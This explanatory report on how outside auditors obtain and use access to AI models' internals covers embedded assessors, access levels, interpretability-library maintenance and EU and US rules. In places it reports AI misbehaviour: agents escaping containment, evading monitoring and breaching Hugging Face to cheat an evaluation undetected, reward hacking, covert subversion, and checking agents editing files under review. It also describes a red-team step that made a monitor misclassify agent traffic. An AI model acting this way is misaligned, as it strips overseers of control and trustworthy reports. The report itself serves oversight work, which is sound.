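The developer could instead run the auditor's code on its own server, much as NDIF does with open-weight models, and return only the results. A probe with direction $\theta$ then returns a single number, $\theta^\top h$, for each activation $h$. This leaks far less, but an auditor who can choose $\theta$ freely could still rebuild the whole vector with $d$ requests, because the direction $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ returns the first number in $h$, $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$ returns the second, and so on. The developer would have to review the probes or limit their number. It would also have to isolate the auditor's code, which could otherwise read the parameters directly. A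 drawback for the auditor is that the developer sees its method as well as its questions.

In a secure room on the developer's premises, the auditor can look at activations freely because the developer controls what leaves. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other fields. European Central Bank inspectors get lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems, and patent lawyers read source code on guarded computers and can't take copies away. The auditor could still take out information in memory or notes. To use a public software library there, the auditor would need the developer to install it and its dependencies.

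Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to staff and internal systems. They can examine the model where the developer runs it and notice things an outsider might not think to ask about. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran the first assessment of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the agents' traffic, which would probably then have gone unmonitored. Embedding also carries the greatest risk for the developer, because assessors overhear conversations and pick up know-how that would be useful to a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest keeping assessors away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners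 must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

Technical methods might one day reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load the parameters, the auditor would load the questions, and only an agreed result would come out. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would publish a digital fingerprint of the parameters and later prove that a probe score came from parameters with that fingerprint, without revealing the parameters themselves. That could confirm whether the auditor had tested the right model, provided the developer also proved that its public service used the same fingerprint. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Even if the computation were perfectly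 sealed, its result could still reveal information, so the loophole with $\theta$ would remain.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access a developer might give, each including everything in the one before it. They designed the levels to match the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | What an evaluator can do |
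|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, checkpoints from training, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | At least 20 working days | Find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the filters' responses | At least 20 working days | Measure rare behaviour more precisely and draw out hidden abilities |
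| AL3 | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with any training objective, the filters themselves | More than 20 working days | Use probes, steering and other white-box methods |

The levels also set what information an evaluator receives. At AL1 an evaluator learns which topics the developer excluded from the training data, and at AL3 they get a detailed breakdown of the data and full reports of internal tests.

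The step from AL1 to AL2 is larger than it may look, because log-probabilities let an evaluator calculate the probability of a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The evaluator can then find that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain dangerous sentence without sampling a million replies and hoping to see it.

Nearly all the interpretability tools need AL3, but the term "grey-box" can mislead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues include some viewing of activations under grey-box access in their general classification, but they don't list activations under AL2. An auditor who negotiates "grey-box access" should make sure the agreement explicitly mentions activations.

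In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly within developers' reach, but wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had also each received less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The access to the models themselves still counts as AL1.

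### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their restricted environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled the records it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

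Without the model, the investigators could not use a probe or any other white-box tool. They could study what the agents wrote and did, but not whether the agents' activations showed awareness of a test or an unstated intention. If a developer keeps the checkpoint and the exact tokens from an incident, an investigator can feed the tokens back through the model and read the activations without repeating the attack. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list transcripts, intermediate checkpoints and enough computing power among what incident investigators may need, so an agreement made in advance could require the developer to keep these available.

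Another lesson from the breach, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented an incident that happened much earlier. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

### OpenAI's pilot

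On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and from the passages of OpenAI's post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Publication | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact | Not listed |
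| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Not given | Findings as the work progresses | Model internals, not specified further |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned second test of its monitors | Not given | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays | Not listed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Not listed |

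Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated job is to look inside the models. OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals during training runs. This could involve work like Goodfire's research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. In September, Goodfire reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that can detect it in real time. Probes like these could flag a training run while the model is still learning to cheat, when the developer can most easily correct it.

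However, this is not quite an audit. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration goes on, but OpenAI's description doesn't commit Goodfire to a public verdict on any particular claim. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it looks much like contract work.

Goodfire's commercial position further complicates its independence. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders considered buying Goodfire and spoke with it several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Goodfire reportedly declined.

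The other three are closer to independent auditors, but activations don't appear in the published descriptions of their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will provide checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and the tools and computing power for independent tests. That wording could cover activations but doesn't guarantee them. The omission is striking because Apollo Research had argued publicly for deeper white-box access.

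METR can sample from checkpoints and study the records of a training run, and it decides what to look for in that run. Transluce, a nonprofit, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw written reasoning, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can request more access, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

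These assessors have an unusual mix of access levels. Much of the information they receive, such as internal transcripts and training records, belongs to AL3, but their listed access to the models is mostly AL1. They will know far more than earlier evaluators did about how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but they may be no more able to check a model's internal computations.

### The dispute over limits

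Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

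OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which is some evidence for the last point. In principles published in September, OpenAI also asks assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers a weakness that still works, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a model misleads its users.

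The publication rules matter as much as the access. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its unredacted report. The public may therefore learn nothing about the models that carry the pre-release risks Apollo Research describes.

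Apollo Research supports these arrangements but warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions.

### Anthropic's terms and the problem of redaction

Anthropic has gone further by giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, as described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The tools might include the interpretability methods Anthropic uses in its own audits, but this is unclear from the announced terms. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less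 access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

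The category for architecture is a particular problem for interpretability because some of the details a second auditor needs to repeat a probe result, such as the layer and the hook point, describe the architecture. METR could report that a probe detected deception in Claude but be unable to publish the details needed to check that result.

Redactions have already made a different kind of finding hard to verify. After METR reported on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why parts were missing. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied that the missing information could help other AI developers move faster, and declined to share it even with the committee. She accepted that this makes it hard for others to check METR's work. Her answer shows why a developer can have a genuine safety reason, as well as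 a commercial one, for withholding technical details. A second evaluator could repeat the analysis inside the company and publish only whether the results matched. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave two government institutes, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses. This access helps the institutes find ways past the filters so that the developers can fix them, but it doesn't include the activations of the models behind the filters. The UK institute built vLLM-Lens, a suitable tool for reading those activations if a developer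 is willing to run it.

### Whose tools do the assessors use?

The published terms only partly answer this question. Goodfire brings its own platform to OpenAI, and Transluce may use "some of our own tooling" there, but the terms don't specify whether either includes open-source interpretability libraries. OpenAI supplies Apollo Research with computing power and tools, but doesn't name the tools. METR uses Anthropic's internal tools when it works with the company. None of these descriptions mentions an open-source interpretability library, so there is no public evidence that an outside assessor has used one on a closed model.

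An assessor who relies on the developer's internal tools also needs to check the tools themselves. A fault in them would affect both parties' findings in the same way, so the findings would agree but be wrong. With an open-source library, the assessor can inspect the code beforehand and test it on an open-weight model where the answer is known.

If the developer won't install the library, the auditor could supply a written procedure instead. For the lie-detection audit of Al Zami and colleagues, this would specify the known and unknowable questions, the fixed denial, the layer as a fraction of the model's depth, and the formula for the direction. The auditor would first run the procedure with nnsight on an open-weight model. The developer would then implement it in its own code and show that the code gives the same scores on that model before using it on the closed one. The auditor would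 withhold some questions until the code was final. The auditor would need scores from only one layer. But the procedure did not work on every model that Al Zami and colleagues tried, so the auditor would also need some replies from the closed model that are already known to be lies.

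## Who maintains the tools?

An auditor can inspect an open-source library before taking it into a developer's offices, but someone still has to maintain it. Most of these tools depend on one or two people, and TransformerLens is an example of what can happen when a maintainer has to stop.

### How TransformerLens changed hands

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, and Joseph Bloom later took over its maintenance. In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to replace him. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he began part-time that April.

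In 2025 Meyer had a working prototype of TransformerBridge but needed money to finish it, so he asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. He requested $10,000 for two months of his time and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

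One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commented on the appeal that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo, which are among OpenAI's current embedded assessors, were therefore using a library whose next version depended on a few donations.

Meyer then needed to step back. Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. He had worked with Meyer on other projects and had contributed to the library since autumn 2025. He released version 3.0 on 17 April. Larson gives Meyer much of the credit for the design and says Meyer helped him finish the release. The handover went well, but it depended on Meyer having a former colleague who already knew the code. Larson doesn't name a funder in his announcement, so it is unclear who has paid for the work since 2025.

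### What happens to last year's code

An auditor who wrote a TransformerLens script in 2025 probably used HookedTransformer. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* confirms that the next major version will remove it. Larson listed the removal among his plans for the year after April 2026 but gave no date.

Until then, old scripts should keep running on version 3, but the code they use is tested less. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the maintainers have switched off HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which run whole models from start to finish, because of a fault in the automatic test system. Changes to the old code are "essentially untested" at that level until the tests return. An auditor who upgrades could therefore get a different result from last year's because of a change that no test caught.

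Moving a simple script to TransformerBridge takes a few changes. In TransformerLens's migration example, the user changes the import and the loading call, then turns on compatibility mode. Migration is harder if the script used an option that the new loading call lacks, such as `first_n_layers`, which loaded only the first part of a model. Scripts that use old short model names, such as "llama-7b-hf", now produce a warning and will fail once the maintainers remove those names.

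The auditor should keep a copy of the old software environment and run the old and new scripts on the same tokens. If the activations match, the auditor can retire the old script. Otherwise, the auditor needs the old environment to find out whether the error is in last year's finding or the new script.

### Who runs the other tools

A team at Northeastern University developed nnsight and runs NDIF, which is funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to NDIF (2025). Grant funding is steadier than donations, although research grants also end. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists ten versions of nnsight between 29 September 2025 and 13 January 2026, two of them on the same day. To speed up the tests that run automatically after each change, the team reduced them to two files in one of the January versions.

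Clément Dumas created nnterp and has also contributed fixes to nnsight. He invites users to add support for new models, but the package page lists no other maintainer and no funder.

SAELens has a similarly small team. An older package page, SAELens' *SAE Lens*, names Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. DepScope's *sae-lens* lists one maintainer and 239 versions as of version 6.43.0. Releases can come quickly, and piwheels' *sae-lens* shows four between 14 and 18 July 2025. The first, 6.0.0, changed how users train and load dictionaries, so a script from early July could need rewriting by mid-month.

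The UK AI Security Institute backs vLLM-Lens, but the package page credits one person, Alan Cooney, with developing it, and Sid Black with an early idea.

Neuronpedia is a website run by someone else, so an auditor can't keep an old version of it as they could with a library. Auditors should export any feature or label that supports a finding and save it with the report.

TransformerLens, SAELens and vLLM-Lens use the MIT licence, as did nnsight when Ecosyste.ms recorded it in October 2024. This licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so an auditor could repair a library after its maintainer left. It also disclaims any warranty, so no one is obliged to fix faults for the auditor.

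### When the software underneath changes

Each tool also depends on larger projects that change on their own schedules. Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) dates that version to 20 May, and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October. That is 13 minor versions in 162 days, or about one every 12 days.

Most updates probably cause no problems, but some require repairs throughout a tool. To support version 5 of *transformers*, TransformerLens had to change how it decoded tokens, how it read some models' position settings, and how it handled the router's scores in mixture-of-experts models. Those scores now came in a different shape, so an auditor's own script for reading them would have needed the same repair.

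PyTorch causes delays too. In June 2026, the contributor danra (2026), in *Update locked PyTorch version to 2.10.0*, proposed moving TransformerLens's development environment from PyTorch 2.7.1 to 2.10.0. Version 2.12.1 was already available, but a package bundled with 2.11 made some of the tests fail. Users could still install newer versions of PyTorch, because the library required only 2.6 or later. But the developers were normally testing TransformerLens on a PyTorch five minor versions behind the one a new user might get.

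A project can prevent this mismatch by setting an upper limit on the PyTorch version, but this blocks anyone whose model needs a newer version. TransformerLens had such a limit and removed it in version 2.14.1, according to its *Releases*.

Some version requirements are strict. The 8 January 2026 version of nnsight required vLLM 0.12 or later and exactly version 3.5.0 of Triton, a package for writing GPU code. An auditor working inside a company might find that the developer's engine uses a different version of Triton, and changing it could alter the model's arithmetic.

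Delays also build up when one tool depends on another, as nnterp does on nnsight. By 19 December 2025, nnsight worked with the latest vLLM, but in October 2026 Dumas still listed vLLM support in nnterp as future work, to be added "when NNsight supports it".

An auditor can avoid sudden changes by freezing every package. The University of Maryland, Baltimore publishes a package list that shows one way to do this, with TransformerLens installed from a local folder alongside PyTorch 2.6.0 and *transformers* 4.52.4. That version of *transformers* predates the change that caused silent bugs in 4.54. But the list identifies TransformerLens only as "TransformerLens-main", without a version number. The main branch changes over time, so a second auditor couldn't tell from the list which code to install. A frozen environment should record the exact version or commit of every package and a checksum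 for each file.

### What auditors need that researchers don't

Researchers can usually upgrade, fix their scripts and carry on. An auditor may have to defend a result two years later, which requires old versions that still work and still get bug fixes. Package indexes keep old versions available, but none of these projects advertises long-term support for them. TransformerLens accepts bug fixes only for its current release and the next one in development, though Larson promises that code written for 3.0 will run unchanged on every later 3.x version. nnsight is less stable. Version 0.5.14 removed a connection setting that worked in 0.5.13, so even an update that changes only the last digit of the version number can break a script.

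Security matters far more when a library runs beside a closed model's parameters, because Python packages normally have the same permissions as the auditor's own code and a malicious one could read the parameters. TransformerLens 3.1.0 had 22 direct dependencies on 30 April 2026, according to depscope, and many of those have dependencies of their own. The listing showed no known vulnerabilities, but there may be unreported ones. The package index PyPI warns that it "cannot guarantee the quality, security or suitability" of what it hosts.

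The package pages for nnsight, nnterp and vLLM-Lens don't mention an independent security review, so the developer or the auditor would have to arrange one. Reading the Python code may not be enough, because nnsight 0.8.4 comes as 24 ready-built files for different operating systems and Python versions, which suggests that part of it is compiled. A reviewer should inspect the source archive and build the package from it. Some models also come with their own code, which TransformerLens runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Whatever the review finds, the developer can run the tools on a machine without internet access and check everything that leaves it.

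Signed releases help with a narrower problem, making sure that nobody has swapped the file. PyPI can verify a signed statement that a file with a certain checksum came from a certain repository. All 25 files of nnsight 0.8.4 have one, dated 23 November 2026, and both files of vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 have one that also names the exact commit. The files of nnterp 1.3.0 have none, because Dumas uploads them by hand. An attacker who took over the repository could still publish a signed malicious version.

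Auditors also need to know when an old result has become doubtful. TransformerLens does the most to inform them. Besides the compatibility table, it has a public file that lists every test the maintainers skip, with the reason and when they should restore it. But neither shows which past results a newly found fault could affect. For example, while adding a GLM model in July, the developers found that the library read a setting for token positions but never applied it. The fault also affected the tests of DeepSeek-V3's attention. The developers explained this in a commit message, which an auditor who had used an earlier version would be unlikely to see. A notice naming the affected versions, models and hook points would be much more useful.

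Finally, someone has to answer questions about the tool when a result is disputed. Larson invites users to report bugs or book a call with him, and nnsight has a public forum. This help is generous but not guaranteed by contract, and a maintainer can leave, as Meyer did. An organisation that relies on a library for audits could pay its maintainer to support one fixed version and publish fault notices. In his appeal, Meyer put two months of his work at $10,000, so this might not cost much.

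### Could coding agents do the maintenance?

AI agents already do some of the maintenance. Claude Fable 5 worked on TransformerLens's July update, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped write danra's PyTorch repair. Larson may eventually automate adapter writing entirely, and vLLM-Lens's page suggests that coding agents can add any hooks the tool lacks. If agents can make a routine repair in hours, relying on a single maintainer is less risky than it seems.

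The July update also shows that agents can help with careful testing. FalconMamba, a state-space model, has an extra normalisation step that is easy to miss. Its adapter comes with a test that removes the step on purpose. The error then rises from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, so the comparison would detect an adapter without the step. The update also corrected a mistake in how the library rebuilt attention for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. The mistake had changed the model's logits by up to 13.6.

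But an adapter can pass TransformerLens's tests and still have faults that matter to an auditor. To count as verified, a model must score 100% on the comparison with Hugging Face's version, but it needs only 75% on the tests of hooks and gradients if its logits and loss match. The MPT models are verified even though they fail a test of whether certain hooks run. An auditor who needs one of those hooks should check the separate scores as well as the status.

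Some mistakes come from trusting a model's documentation. According to the settings of Cohere's models, the tokenizer doesn't add a marker at the start of the text, but it does. An agent that read only the settings file would get this wrong, so TransformerLens tells contributors to run the tokenizer and check the result.

For an audit, a person or agent other than the adapter's author should write the tests and keep them where that author can't change them. Bai and colleagues' checking agents, for instance, sometimes edited the files they were reviewing. Someone should then run the full-size model with its real parameters and confirm that each hook the audit uses reads from the intended point. A named person should approve the result, because an agent can't be called back two years later to defend it.

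## What do laws and audit standards ask of internal evidence?

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have adopted or proposed duties to document AI systems, report incidents and give outside evaluators access to models. None of the main rules now in force mentions activations or any interpretability method, although some are broad enough to cover them.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

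The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include biometric identification, tools for courts, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks.

Providers of high-risk systems have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV of the Act lists what it must contain. Mahale quotes the two points closest to interpretability. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs.

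Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability, which includes the search for circuits, the obvious source of such evidence. But neither the description of general logic nor point 2(e) requires activations or any interpretability method. A provider could describe the general logic by explaining the model's architecture and training. Point 2(e) is part of an assessment of human oversight, so a well-designed display for the staff who supervise the system might satisfy it.

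The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the documentation to identify the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and the versions of relevant software. These details may be more useful to an auditor than the items above, because the auditor needs them to check that the tool has opened the right model.

The European Union's documentation duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempts systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

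Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The amendment left the article's start date unchanged, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use this right before December 2027.

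Article 86 doesn't require activations or an interpretability method either, and a company that used one could give unreliable explanations. Mahale's program also turned circuits into statements for an affected person, based on which part of the input mattered. Even with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs of analyses led to different ones.

### The EU's power to examine models

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment to the EU AI Act does not delay them. Article 92, which lets the EU evaluate these models, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on the article.

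*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to evaluate a model. The Office may do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a provider that refuses access.

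That wording doesn't mention activations, but it would seem to cover an API that returns them, or an open-source library running on the developer's servers. Article 92 is a stronger basis for access than the voluntary programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the right of access belongs to the Commission, and the article gives none to auditors the Commission has not appointed.

The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under Article 75a, the Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and keep data and documents. It can also appoint outside auditors to help. If the data a company must keep includes checkpoints and saved tokens, investigators could study a model's activations after an incident, which they could not do after the Hugging Face breach. But the Office's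 inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and a developer may keep its parameters elsewhere.

Developers of general-purpose models can also follow a code of practice. The amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues designed access levels around the code for general-purpose AI, but these are only a proposal, so they don't oblige developers to provide activations.

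Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool or component in it to agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the maintainers of a library such as TransformerLens would not have to give the provider this help, even after the rule takes effect.

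### California and the US Congress

California's SB 53 already applies to developers of the most capable models. As Goyal and colleagues explain, it requires them to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly as involving death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach.

The outside investigation of the breach therefore depended on terms agreed with OpenAI. Three researchers worked on seven questions that both sides had settled beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Even when SB 53's reporting duty applies, a developer can report an incident without providing activations or using any interpretability method.

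The proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, would go further by requiring audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. None of these items specifically requires activations or an interpretability method. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill comes from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

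Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

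If lawmakers require developers to give auditors access, they shouldn't require the same access for every audit. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules should consider an auditor's access, data and computing power together, because more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. In their experiments, access to hidden layers helped detect lies but hardly helped measure fairness. A law could require the access needed to answer each audit's question and make the developer justify a refusal.

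### Where the standards are missing

Laws like the AI Act leave most technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. These standards are late, which the European Union gives as one of its main reasons for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, so they can't yet guide an auditor who wants to report on a probe or a circuit.

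The amendment also includes a list of codes that testing bodies must use to describe the systems they are qualified to assess. The codes sort systems by type, such as generative AI and AI agents. None covers expertise in examining a model's internals, so a body could qualify to assess generative AI without that expertise.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien urges the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, to work with developers on standards for evaluators' access to activations, information about training data, deployment settings and the results of internal tests. He also cites NIST AI 800-4, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems after release. The report found broad agreement that such monitoring is necessary, but it also found that the methods and even the terminology were still immature.

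Lan and colleagues' call for shared guidelines and OpenAI's remarks on embedded assessment also suggest that the standards have not been written yet. An auditor who reports a probe score today probably has no recognised technical standard to follow.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) cites ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard from 2013, and the principle that auditors should base their conclusions on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The principle also applies to model activations, but it doesn't specify how to judge whether a feature label is appropriate evidence of deception. Critics found a similar problem in early audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A formal audit report could still be weak when nobody had specified the criteria or what evidence was relevant.

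### Levels of assurance and audit cards

An audit report should also make clear how much a reader can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best audits of AI companies today, as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and take a broader view of its risks.

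"Frontier AI Auditing" describes the top two of its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. This standard is hard for interpretability evidence to meet. If the developer supplies the activations, even a very accurate probe may do little to raise the assurance level, because the auditor still has to trust the company about what the probe has read.

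Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report should also list the assumptions its findings depend on, and a finding should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. To keep auditors honest, they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors of US public companies.

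Another proposal, audit cards, would standardise how evaluators describe their work. In Goyal and colleagues' description, each card would include the auditor's level and type of access. For internal evidence, "white-box access" would be too vague an entry, because it might describe both an auditor who received one layer's activations from the developer's server and one who could run any code on the parameters. Only the second could check the reading at other layers.

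### When a report cites the wrong evidence

A report can include internal evidence and still use it badly. Yoo tested this with reports written by a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model had to audit passages from laws and policies on AI, identify the main obligations, exceptions and gaps in each passage, and cite evidence for every finding. The test covered 60 cases from 11 documents.

The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passages. It included labels from sparse autoencoders, predictions from the logit lens, results of steering, and short descriptions of activations in words. Yoo kept everything else fixed, so that the report on case $i$ under condition $c$ was

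$$r_{i,c} = f(x_i, R, A, E_{i,c}),$$

where $x_i$ is the passage, $R$ the instructions, $A$ the model writing the report and $E_{i,c}$ the evidence. Only the evidence changed between conditions.

The ten conditions produced 600 reports. One condition gave the model only the passage. Another added text notes from a program that picked out sentences containing words such as "risk" or "compliance". Five used a single kind of internal evidence, and one combined several. Another combined the text notes with the internal evidence. The last secretly used internal evidence from a different case.

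Reviewers first wrote their own answers from the passages. They then used a 1-to-5 scale to score 240 reports covering four of the conditions. For misuse, a lower score is better.

| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Support from the text | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Text notes and internal evidence | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
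| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Adding internal evidence to the text notes made reports slightly more useful. Usefulness rose in 17 cases, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 40. If the added evidence made no difference, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$\frac{2\,(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1)}{2^{20}} \approx 0.003 .$$

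The improvement is probably real, but the internal evidence may not be the reason for it. Reports with both kinds of evidence drew on about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 for those with text notes alone, and Yoo didn't test a combined package of the same size as the notes. Misuse also rose in all 60 cases.

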